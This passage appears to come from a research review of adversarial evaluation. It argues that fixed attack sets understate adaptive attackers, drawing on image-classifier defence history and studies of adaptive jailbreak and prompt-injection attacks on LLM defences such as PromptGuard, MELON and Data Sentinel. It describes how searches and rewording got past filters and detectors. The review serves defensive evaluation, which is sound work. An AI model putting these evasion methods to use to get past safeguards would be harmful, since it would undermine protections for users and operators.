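Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counted 1 per cent of refusals as successful attacks, independently each time, then after 100 tries it would have recorded a success on 63 per cent of the requests that the model refused every time. In this experiment, after 1,000 tries with random letter changes against Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 98 per cent according to one judge and 88 per cent according to the other.

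The main limit here is that the tries are independent, so the attacker could send all thousand at once without reading a reply. If the attacker learns from the replies, the success rate rises with successive tries. Against model A it would rise from about 2 per cent to 60, which no formula with a fixed p for each request can represent.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a developer may test a model on a few thousand queries, but the public will send it billions. A failure too rare to show up in testing may then happen every day. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63 per cent.

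For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's reply will show the harmful behaviour, even if no reply has shown it yet. They then forecast the highest such probability among a much larger number of queries. The method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record. Each probability p becomes a score:

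ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a threshold ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ increases. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score that only one query in n would exceed.

In their main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team took samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and used the ten highest scores in each to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a rival method that fits a curve to all the queries. The gap was wider when the team forecast how often a query would exceed a given danger level. Their method was typically off by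 a factor of six or seven and the rival by a factor of thousands, so the typical query is evidently a poor guide to the worst one.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but not quite the same as the probability of a useful answer. In a smaller test, the team sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

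Jones and colleagues describe the attackers in their experiments as non-adaptive. Their forecast requires later queries to come from the same source as the test queries, but they acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. An attacker who finds one of the strong variants against model A stops drawing from the list of 100 and sends that variant every time, so the test sample no longer represents their queries. The method could also miss the strong variants if the test sample happened to contain only weak ones. The ten highest rates would then all be 1 per cent, with no sign of the strong variants' 60 per cent rate.

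A tester could search for the worst query directly. Jones and colleagues object that the tester may find failures too rare to come up in use, and may miss others by looking in the wrong place. The first objection is reasonable for ordinary users but weaker for attackers, since someone who finds a rare failure can repeat it as often as they like.

### Experiments designed to find a maximum

Statisticians faced the same conflict in industry long before language models existed. A factorial experiment estimates the effects of all its factors with equal precision, but someone looking for the best setting doesn't need most of those estimates. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician L. J. Savage complained in 1947 that factorial designs spend observations on "exploring regions that may be of no interest", and recommended using earlier results to adjust the experiment at each stage. Frey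 (2008), in *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*, quotes them as a minority view. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), Robbins noted that until shortly before then, statistical theory had covered only experiments whose samples were fully determined beforehand.

In *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II*, the statistician George Box (1999) recalls suggesting statistically designed experiments to chemists and engineers at the British chemical company ICI, which he joined in 1948. They told him they had tried that and it didn't work. They had planned huge factorial experiments in advance, then abandoned them after a few runs because they saw from the early results that they needed much higher temperatures and pressures, and that some important factors had been left out of the design.

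Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson developed an alternative in *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions* (1951) for work in which "experimentation is sequential and the error fairly small". The experimenter first runs a small factorial or fractional design to estimate which direction improves the result fastest. The experimenter then moves in that direction until the improvement stops, and runs a new design around the best point so far. When simple steps no longer help, the experimenter fits a curved surface to look for a peak.

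Box and Liu (1998) demonstrate this with paper helicopters in *Product Design with Response Surface Methods*. They varied eight features in a fractional design of 16 helicopters, whose flights averaged 2.23 seconds. Three dimensions (wing length, body length and body width) made a clear difference, so Box and Liu built five more helicopters with steadily longer wings and smaller bodies. The third flew for 3.47 seconds and the next two did worse. Further rounds produced flights of over four seconds. The average of the first 16 designs would have been a poor forecast of what a few rounds of searching could achieve.

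Someone attacking a chatbot is in a similar position to the ICI chemists. Each result arrives within seconds and can shape the next attempt, and the attacker can add a factor that nobody had listed.

A still simpler search changes one factor at a time, keeping each change if it improves the result and reversing it if not. Textbooks usually warn against this. Yu and Joseph (2026), in *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*, repeat the standard objection that one such sequence measures effects only near its starting point and cannot detect interactions. But a search can benefit from an interaction without detecting it. Suppose a request succeeds 30 per cent of the time when plain, 35 per cent with role-play, 2 per cent with encoding, and 50 per cent with both. Encoding has a negative main effect, so somebody choosing operators by their averages would leave it out and get 35 per cent. An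 attacker who adds role-play first and then tries encoding would keep both and get 50 per cent. The order matters, because an attacker who tried encoding first would drop it and end up at 35 per cent.

Daniel Frey, an engineer at MIT, and Hungjen Wang worked out in 2006 when this kind of search does well. In their model, the result is a sum of main effects, two-factor interactions and random error:

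y = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + ε

where each xᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on the setting of factor i. Switching one factor shows its main effect plus its interactions with the current settings of all the others. The experimenter can't separate these, but doesn't need to, because their sum determines whether the change helps. Frey reports that the search tends to exploit main effects when interactions are small and the interactions themselves when they are large.

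Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (2003), had already compared the two approaches in simulations based on 27 published full factorial experiments with 66 measured outcomes. They judged each approach by the improvement it achieved, not by how accurately it estimated effects. The table shows the percentage of the possible improvement, at the lowest and highest levels of random error in the results that Frey presents:

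| Interactions | Adaptive, no error | Fractional, no error | Adaptive, high error | Fractional, high error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 99 | 69 | 75 |
| Moderate | 96 | 90 | 64 | 70 |
| Strong | 86 | 67 | 56 | 50 |
| Dominant | 80 | 39 | 59 | 35 |

The adaptive search does much better than the fractional design when interactions are strong, but worse when interactions are weak and the measurements are noisy. Jailbreak measurements are noisy because a single reply usually counts as a success or a failure. To separate a success rate of 35 per cent from one of 50 per cent by two standard errors, an attacker would need about 85 tries at each setting. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities for each word would probably need fewer.

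No strategy works on every problem. In *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, which first appeared in the 1950s, Box (1991) imagines a game in which one player picks a search strategy and a "devil's advocate" picks a problem that defeats it. The advocate defeats one-factor-at-a-time search with large interactions, fractional designs with large three-factor interactions (as in the example with role-play, encoding and authority), and a grid with a flat plane that has a single point sticking up. Adaptive attackers get the most from feedback when it shows partial progress. The three-operator attack would therefore also defeat the adaptive search, because an attacker who adds one operator at a time sees 2 per cent at every step until the last and has no reason to keep going.

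### Reporting the best result and the total reach

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additions to the attack success rate. Their concern is that most attacks have settings, such as the number of rounds or the choice of template, and that papers often report a result for just one or a few combinations. The first addition, the Variant Sensitivity Measure, compares the best variant with the mean of all those tested:

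VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

The first measure is zero if every variant works equally well and close to 1 if the best variant is far above the mean. The second, Union Coverage, is the share of requests that at least one variant breaks.

They tested two attacks on small open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. They ran PAIR, the automated rewriting attack, with three templates and one to three rounds. The other attack, bijection learning, teaches the target a code through examples and then sends the request in that code. They ran it with 36 combinations of settings.

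| Attack and target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Bijection learning on Mistral-7B had a mean success rate of 15.9 per cent, a fifth of its best result, but every request succeeded with at least one of the 36 variants. Someone who saw only the mean would badly underestimate the attack.

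However, the best bijection variant for each of the three models encodes nothing. One setting is the number of letters that the code leaves unchanged, and in these variants it is 26, the whole alphabet. On Mistral-7B, the best variant that did use a code succeeded only 28 per cent of the time, so the 81 per cent is not evidence that the code works.

The Variant Sensitivity Measure also depends on which variants the tester includes. Leaving out the three settings that change the most letters would lower it from 0.80 to 0.65 on Mistral-7B, with no change in the attack or the model. Its values are therefore hard to compare across papers unless the papers test the same variants.

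Maple and colleagues take the gap between the best variant and Union Coverage as evidence that different variants break different requests. But using more variants also means making more attempts. On Mistral-7B with three rounds, the three PAIR templates succeeded against 53, 55 and 69 per cent of requests. If their successes were independent, together they would reach 93 per cent, more than the 88 per cent observed. Running the best template three times might have reached a similar total, but the experiment did not test this.

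Critics might reply that the best result is what an attacker can actually achieve. Maple and colleagues agree that it should stay, and want the other figures beside it. The two invented models with 100 variants show why one figure isn't enough. If tries are independent and every request is equally hard, the expected results are:

| | Mean ASR | Best variant | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
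| Model A | 2.2% | 60% | 0.96 | 94% |
| Model B | 3.0% | 3% | 0 | 95% |

Union Coverage is nearly the same for the two models because it measures what an attacker can get with 100 queries per request. With only one query per request, using the best variant, an attacker would get twenty times as many harmful answers from A as from B.

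## What did fixed attack sets hide in image-classifier research?

Models A and B are invented, but the same problem has occurred many times in research on image classifiers, the programs that label pictures as "truck" or "frog". Researchers would propose a defence, test it with a few standard attacks and report a high score. Others then designed attacks for that particular defence, and the score usually fell, often to near zero.

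### A limit on the attacker

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that such changes can often reduce the accuracy of even a classifier that outperforms people to the level of random guessing or below.

To compare defences, researchers had to agree on what "slightly" means, and most adopted a numerical limit. If x is the original image, y its correct label and f the classifier, the attacker wins by finding any image x′ for which

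f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The second condition means no colour value in the image may change by more than ε. A common choice is 8/255, which lets each value move by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly under every change within the limit. Testers can't try every change, so they run attacks and measure the share of images on which every attack fails. That share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may lower it.

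The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the loss, a number that rises as the classifier moves away from the right label, and the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. PGD shifts every pixel a little in that direction, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats this dozens or hundreds of times.

### Blocking the attack without fixing the classifier

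PGD searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient of the model's loss. A defence can stop it by making the gradient useless, for example by turning the loss into flat steps, even if all the adversarial examples are still there. Researchers call this gradient masking.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that a classifier can block gradient attacks by accident. A classifier gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of the classifier's answers, so it has the same adversarial examples as before. But the probability of the top label may now round to 1, and the gradient then rounds to zero. One published model had scores so extreme that a gradient attack with the usual loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.3 to 79.7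 per cent, while a set of four different attacks lowered it to 40.2 per cent.

### Three rounds of broken defences

By 2017, so many defences had failed that some researchers tried instead to detect and reject adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. One doesn't know the detector exists, one knows everything about it, and one knows its design but has to develop attacks on a copy they build themselves.

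One detector, which monitored the classifier's inner layers, caught 99 per cent of the images from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that also did not target the detector, it caught 81 per cent and wrongly flagged 28 per cent of ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and detector into a single function with an extra label, "adversarial", and ran the strong attack on the combination. The resulting images fooled both, with changes that were a third larger than before but still invisible to a person.

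Another detector succeeded because it was tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose borders are almost always blank. The usual attacks left faint marks in those borders, and the detector relied on them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it found no difference between attacked and ordinary images.

The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the network, ran it 30 times and measured how much the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack aimed at this detector failed, as it still caught 60 per cent of the images. If they had stopped there, they might have called the detector robust. Instead, they worked out that their combined function guided the search poorly, replaced it with one that required each image to fool many randomised copies of the network at once, and succeeded 98 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes to the images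 had to be about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them.

The attacker didn't need to know the detector's parameters either. Against one detector, images built using a copy that the attacker had trained on different data succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to use the strongest known attacks, to show that an attacker who targets the defence also fails, to report false alarms, and to test on more than MNIST. They also asked researchers to publish their code, which was missing for seven of the ten detectors.

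A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had argued that their defences would withstand white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and the other partly, under the limits the developers had set.

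"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" adapted its attack to the way each defence disrupted the gradient. Where a defence included a step with no usable gradient, the attack ran the step as normal but used a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. For random defences, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. One such defence resized and padded each image at random, and its developers had dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Attacking with the averaged gradient cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero.

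Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, with more ones for higher values. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which a classifier trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels, and reported 80 per cent accuracy. The new attack reduced that to 30 per cent, while adversarial training alone kept about 50 per cent. Adding the encoding lowered accuracy under attack because the classifier had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened. The two defences that didn't rely on masked gradients both used adversarial training, and their modest claims held up.

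Athalye and his co-authors also recommended scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. If r(x, a) is 1 when the classifier labels image x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise, a tester should report

meanₓ minₐ r(x, a) instead of minₐ meanₓ r(x, a)

If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, the second formula gives a robust accuracy of 50 per cent. But an attacker who can use both reduces the classifier's accuracy to zero.

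Researchers took much of this advice. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got past every one. Five of the results on CIFAR-10 show how much the outcomes varied:

| Defence | Reported accuracy | After the new attack | Main change to the attack |
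|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 50% | 0.16% | Averaged the gradient over 20,000 nearby points |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Took larger steps and more of them, then added a second attack |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Removed calculations that made the gradient unstable |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Included the defence's random mixing in every step |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Aimed at one wrong label at a time |

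The first three defences collapsed. Accuracy with mixup inference fell to about 42.5 per cent, the same classifier's accuracy without it. The last defence kept much of its accuracy, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could reduce it much further. So "thirteen out of thirteen" means that every original test overstated robustness, not that every defence was worthless.

Some of the new attacks needed little ingenuity. Against ensemble diversity, a defence that trains several classifiers to make different errors, tripling the step size alone cut accuracy from 48 to 26 per cent, and running 250 steps cut it to 10 per cent. Its developers had tried many standard attacks, but they ran PGD and two close variants for only ten steps.

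Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample isn't random, but they made the choice before knowing the results. They recommended simple attacks, because it is easier to see why a simple attack fails, and wanted evaluations to concentrate on attacks designed by hand for the specific defence. Copying an adaptive attack from an earlier paper isn't enough, because anybody can build a weak defence that stops that particular attack.

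### The case for a standard attack

If every evaluation needs its own expert, results from different papers are hard to compare. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get their tests wrong. They built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that causes a misclassification, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

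Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 published models had lower accuracy than their original papers reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The ranking also changed. Among 25 CIFAR-10 models with the same perturbation limit of 8/255, the one with the highest reported accuracy fell from 68.7 per cent to 36.5 per cent and dropped to seventeenth place.

Croce and Hein's results contain a real counterpart to models A and B. One model is by Wang and Zhang (2019), and the other is an adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues (2018). The figures are percentages of images still labelled correctly, so higher is safer:

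| | PGD, usual loss | PGD, new loss | Smallest change | Random search | Mean of four | Best attack per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 48.8 | 26.9 |
| Madry and colleagues | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 46.7 | 44.0 |

The first model looks slightly safer when results are averaged over the four attacks, but it is much weaker against an attacker who uses whichever attack works. DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, crossed many attacks with many defences and reported averages of this kind. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Carlini criticised DEEPSEC for this averaging.

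RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every model, made progress visible. Under AutoAttack, the 2018 model in the table has a robust accuracy of 44.0 per cent, and the 2021 leader, which was trained on extra images, had 66.6 per cent. Other attacks lowered the leader's score by only 0.02 points. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and reports that robust models have moved closer to standard models in ordinary accuracy but remain well behind them.

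AutoAttack runs the same search procedure on every classifier, and the search produces different images for each one. A jailbreak grid with fixed prompts gives every model the same inputs, so AutoAttack's success doesn't justify that design.

### Why it worked for images, and where it fell short

The limit ε restricts the attacker to images within a known distance of the original. Testers can therefore search the whole set of allowed images, and for some classifiers they can prove that no image in it fools the classifier. In an MNIST example from Croce and Hein, AutoAttack left one model with an accuracy of 93.96 per cent, and a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.32 per cent against any attack within the limit. Future attacks within the limit can therefore lower the measured score by at most 0.64 points, whereas no such guarantee exists for a chatbot's score on a jailbreak grid.

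The guarantee covers only changes within the limit, so it does not cover an attacker who rotates or recolours the image. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient.

RobustBench also excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation for each image, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making the classifier more robust. For the models it accepts, a warning flag marks results that may be unreliable, and the organisers invite adaptive attacks and publish the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

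Tramèr and colleagues tested four of the same defences as Croce and Hein. On two of them, their tailored attacks succeeded completely while AutoAttack succeeded only partly. One was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest signals in each layer, so that tiny changes to the image make the loss jump. The tailored attack cut its accuracy to 0.16 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent under AutoAttack. The separate results for each attack within AutoAttack did include a standard warning sign of gradient masking, because random search, which ignores the gradient, did better than all three gradient attacks.

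Hand-made attacks weren't always stronger than automated ones. ME-Net is a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. The automated AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 26.3 per cent, while Tramèr and colleagues' hand-made attack reduced one to 32 per cent, although the two teams may have used different versions. The evidence supports running both kinds of attack and reporting the lower accuracy.

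### ImageNet-C, a grid without an opponent

Image research also had a benchmark much closer to today's safety grids. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur, to photographs. The two factors are corruption type and severity, and results are usually averaged over both.

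As in a safety grid, the average score depends on which tests the designers include. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations, shifts or hidden parts. A method that helps with noise and blur therefore improves seven of the scores in the average, but the benchmark has no score for helping with rotation.

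In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Eric Mintun and colleagues (2021) asked whether gains on ImageNet-C carry over to other corruptions. They found that recent training methods did markedly worse on corruptions chosen to look unlike those in the benchmark. ImageNet-C includes extra corruptions for validation, but these look too similar to the main ones to be a good check. A safety grid has the same weakness if its held-out prompts are new wordings of the operators it already contains.

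Unlike an attacker, even an unfamiliar corruption such as fog doesn't change when a classifier learns to cope with it. Random noise rarely produces the particular combination of pixel changes that fools a classifier, whereas an attacker searches for it, so a network can resist the noise and still fail under attack. A defence can also fail against attackers but help with ordinary changes to an image. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, for common perturbations, and found that a defence attackers had already bypassed made classifiers substantially more robust to them.

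### Why language models are harder

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that language models lack most of what made the image problem manageable. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the correct label changes too, so the attack isn't interesting. It therefore makes sense to allow only small changes to the original image. A chatbot should never give harmful help, whatever the input, so there is no original to stay close to and almost any text is allowed. Yet some inputs clearly shouldn't count as attacks, such as a request to repeat harmful text the attacker supplied.

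Searching for attacks is also harder with language models. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel, and no formula measures how harmful a reply is, so attackers often maximise a substitute, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help. Algorithms found worse failures than people did in image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues wrote that people were still better at finding them in language models, so a tester can't simply run a program like AutoAttack and trust the result.

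A chatbot's reply also needs a judge to score it, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. If a developer screens replies with the same judge that the benchmark uses, the product is guaranteed a perfect score, even if the judge misses harmful replies. Companies may update their models without notice, so two teams can test different systems under the same name.

Rando and colleagues also discuss objections from people who see the change more favourably. The new problems may be messy because they are real, whereas the 8/255 limit was always artificial. Preventing jailbreaks may even be simpler in principle, since a model only has to avoid certain behaviour, while a classifier has to choose the right label every time. Several imperfect safeguards together may also give enough protection in practice.

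The 2026 version, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, makes the same central argument. In the 2025 version, Rando and colleagues advise researchers who want scientific progress to study small, formally defined problems, as image-classifier researchers did with ε.

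## What happens to language-model defences when the attacker adapts?

Language-model defences have no limit like ε and no reliable standard attack, so a tester has to work out how to attack each one. Nasr and colleagues chose a method for each of the twelve defences they tested. Their paper came out in October 2025 and appeared at USENIX Security in 2026.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

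Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction that an algorithm has tuned to prevent harmful replies. Three more (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, which are separate programs designed to detect attacks.

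The other two defences rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model doesn't repeat the word. MELON runs the task a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same actions in both runs, the incoming text probably caused them.

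Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks in four ways. Gradient search adjusts the attack using the model's gradients. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding attempts that score well. In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites promising past attempts, guided by the target's replies and by a second model's score from 1 to 10. The team used graded scores because a yes or no would have turned the search into random guessing. In the fourth method, people looked for attacks in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

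Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO, 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tested against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker switched the model to a different task, which the model performed with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

The team tested the other eight defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and calendars to do tasks for a user. AgentDojo supplies fixed templates for prompt injections, and the team compared one of these with an evolutionary search of up to 800 queries per scenario. MetaSecAlign, a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, gave in to the template 5 per cent of the time and to the search 96 per cent. The other seven defences can be added to any model. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro,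 with GPT-5 Mini in the last column:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack | Search | Median queries to succeed | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
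| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, yet the search succeeded in 47 to 81 per cent of the scenarios. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but with it the model completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74 per cent when undefended.

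Some of the contrasts in the paper are sharper than those in the table. For instance, Nasr and colleagues say that static attacks on Spotlighting succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. That figure appears to come from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the template. Static attacks succeeded 28 per cent of the time when Spotlighting was run on Gemini.

### People against the search

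The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

This comparison favours the people, because it pools everybody who tried a scenario but counts only one run of the search. If 300 people each had an independent 2 per cent chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.8 per cent of the time. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect several runs of the search to do considerably better than one, because its results vary a lot between runs.

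The contest still shows that the search missed attacks that people could find. A developer who had run only the search and found no attacks would have been wrong to call those scenarios safe.

### What a broken defence proves

One reliable attack refutes a claim that a defence stops nearly everything. Nasr and colleagues could therefore choose the attack they thought most likely to work and allow it a large budget, as a real attacker may do. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because the automated search sometimes raised its score without achieving the attacker's goal. Their results show that the low success rates of static attacks underestimated what a capable attacker can do.

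The same choices make the results poorly suited to comparing the defences. The team followed each defence's original test where it could, so the benchmarks differ, and it warns that the numbers are not necessarily comparable.

The study also doesn't measure how often real attacks succeed or what resources they require. Contest participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, and the search used against the filters received each filter's confidence score. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email to a stranger usually sees neither, but may be able to practise on their own copy of the system.

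Most of the contest's submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, the average success rate per submission across six models was 4.8 per cent without the defence and about 1 per cent with it, although people did eventually get past it. The drop suggests real protection, but it could also reflect a difference in participants' skill or effort between the two versions. Such a difference probably affected the PromptGuard challenge, where the average rose from 3.8 to 9.1 per cent when the filter was on, since a filter is unlikely to help attackers.

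### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared static and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences, using AgentDojo and the same two small models throughout. For each defence, they took the most successful of five static attacks and of six adaptive ones. The average attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7 per cent with static attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, and from 12.4 to 23.9 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B.

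The average for Qwen hides large differences between defences:

| Defence (Qwen3-4B) | Best static attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |

The two defences that only rearrange the prompt did about as well against adaptive attacks as against static ones. PIGuard, which had looked nearly perfect, did about as badly as Spotlighting. He et al. explain that filters such as PIGuard learn to recognise known attacks, so an attacker can get past them by rewording an attack without changing its goal.

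However, the two columns use different test cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks took too many resources to run on that many, so the team ran them on 40. It chose those 40 because a fixed template had already worked on them against the undefended model. Easier cases would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing. With no defence, the rate rose by 11 points, more than half of the average rise of 20. With only 40 cases, each adaptive success rate also has a standard error of up to about eight points.

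The adaptive attacks were also rather weak, so the results understate the gap in one respect. The best attack broke the undefended Qwen model in only 57.5 per cent of the 40 cases, even though a fixed template had already worked on these cases. An attacker who tried the old templates first and then searched would have done better. But the choice of cases exaggerates the gap, and the data don't show which effect is larger.

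Both studies mostly concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. This makes success easier to check, because the agent either took the attacker's action or didn't.

Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, a paper from a student workshop at the EACL conference, tested harmful requests instead. They used three programs that developers normally use to improve a model's instructions, and set them to make its replies more harmful. A judge, GPT-5.1, rated each reply from 0 (safe) to 1 (actively dangerous), and the programs used these ratings to revise the instructions. The most effective program, SIMBA, raised the average on all four models:

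| Model | Before | After SIMBA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.046 | 0.347 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.623 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.090 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.774 |

These increases are a weaker test of static benchmarks than they seem. The "before" column has harmful requests with a one-line instruction to answer. A grid would also include disguised versions of those requests, so a fixed list of disguises might have produced part of the increase. The programs also rewrote the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which an ordinary chatbot user can't change. The same judge guided the search and scored the result, so some of the increase may come from its mistakes, and the team checked only 25 ratings by hand.

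### Feedback or more attempts?

An adaptive attacker usually learns from the model's replies and gets many more tries than a grid allows. The extra tries can be a large advantage even without feedback, as they were for the random letter changes that Feng and colleagues tested. Most comparisons of static and adaptive attacks, including those by He and colleagues and Shamsi and colleagues, change both the feedback and the number of tries at once.

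The evolutionary search on AgentDojo produced eight new attempts at each step. If each attempt counted as one query, the median of 13 queries against undefended Gemini falls in the second batch, after a single round of feedback. The static figure comes from one well-known template, so much of the jump from 30 to 100 per cent for Gemini probably came from better-written attacks and a few extra tries rather than from feedback. Against undefended GPT-5 Mini the median was 58 queries, which falls in the eighth batch, so feedback had more opportunity to improve the attacks.

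*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML conference, tests models against attackers that adapt. In each of its 21 scenarios, a model does a job, such as reviewing code or summarising a meeting, while an attacker tries to make it break a rule. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in a total of 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered every earlier round, while the defender started each round with no memory of the others, as a chatbot does in a new conversation.

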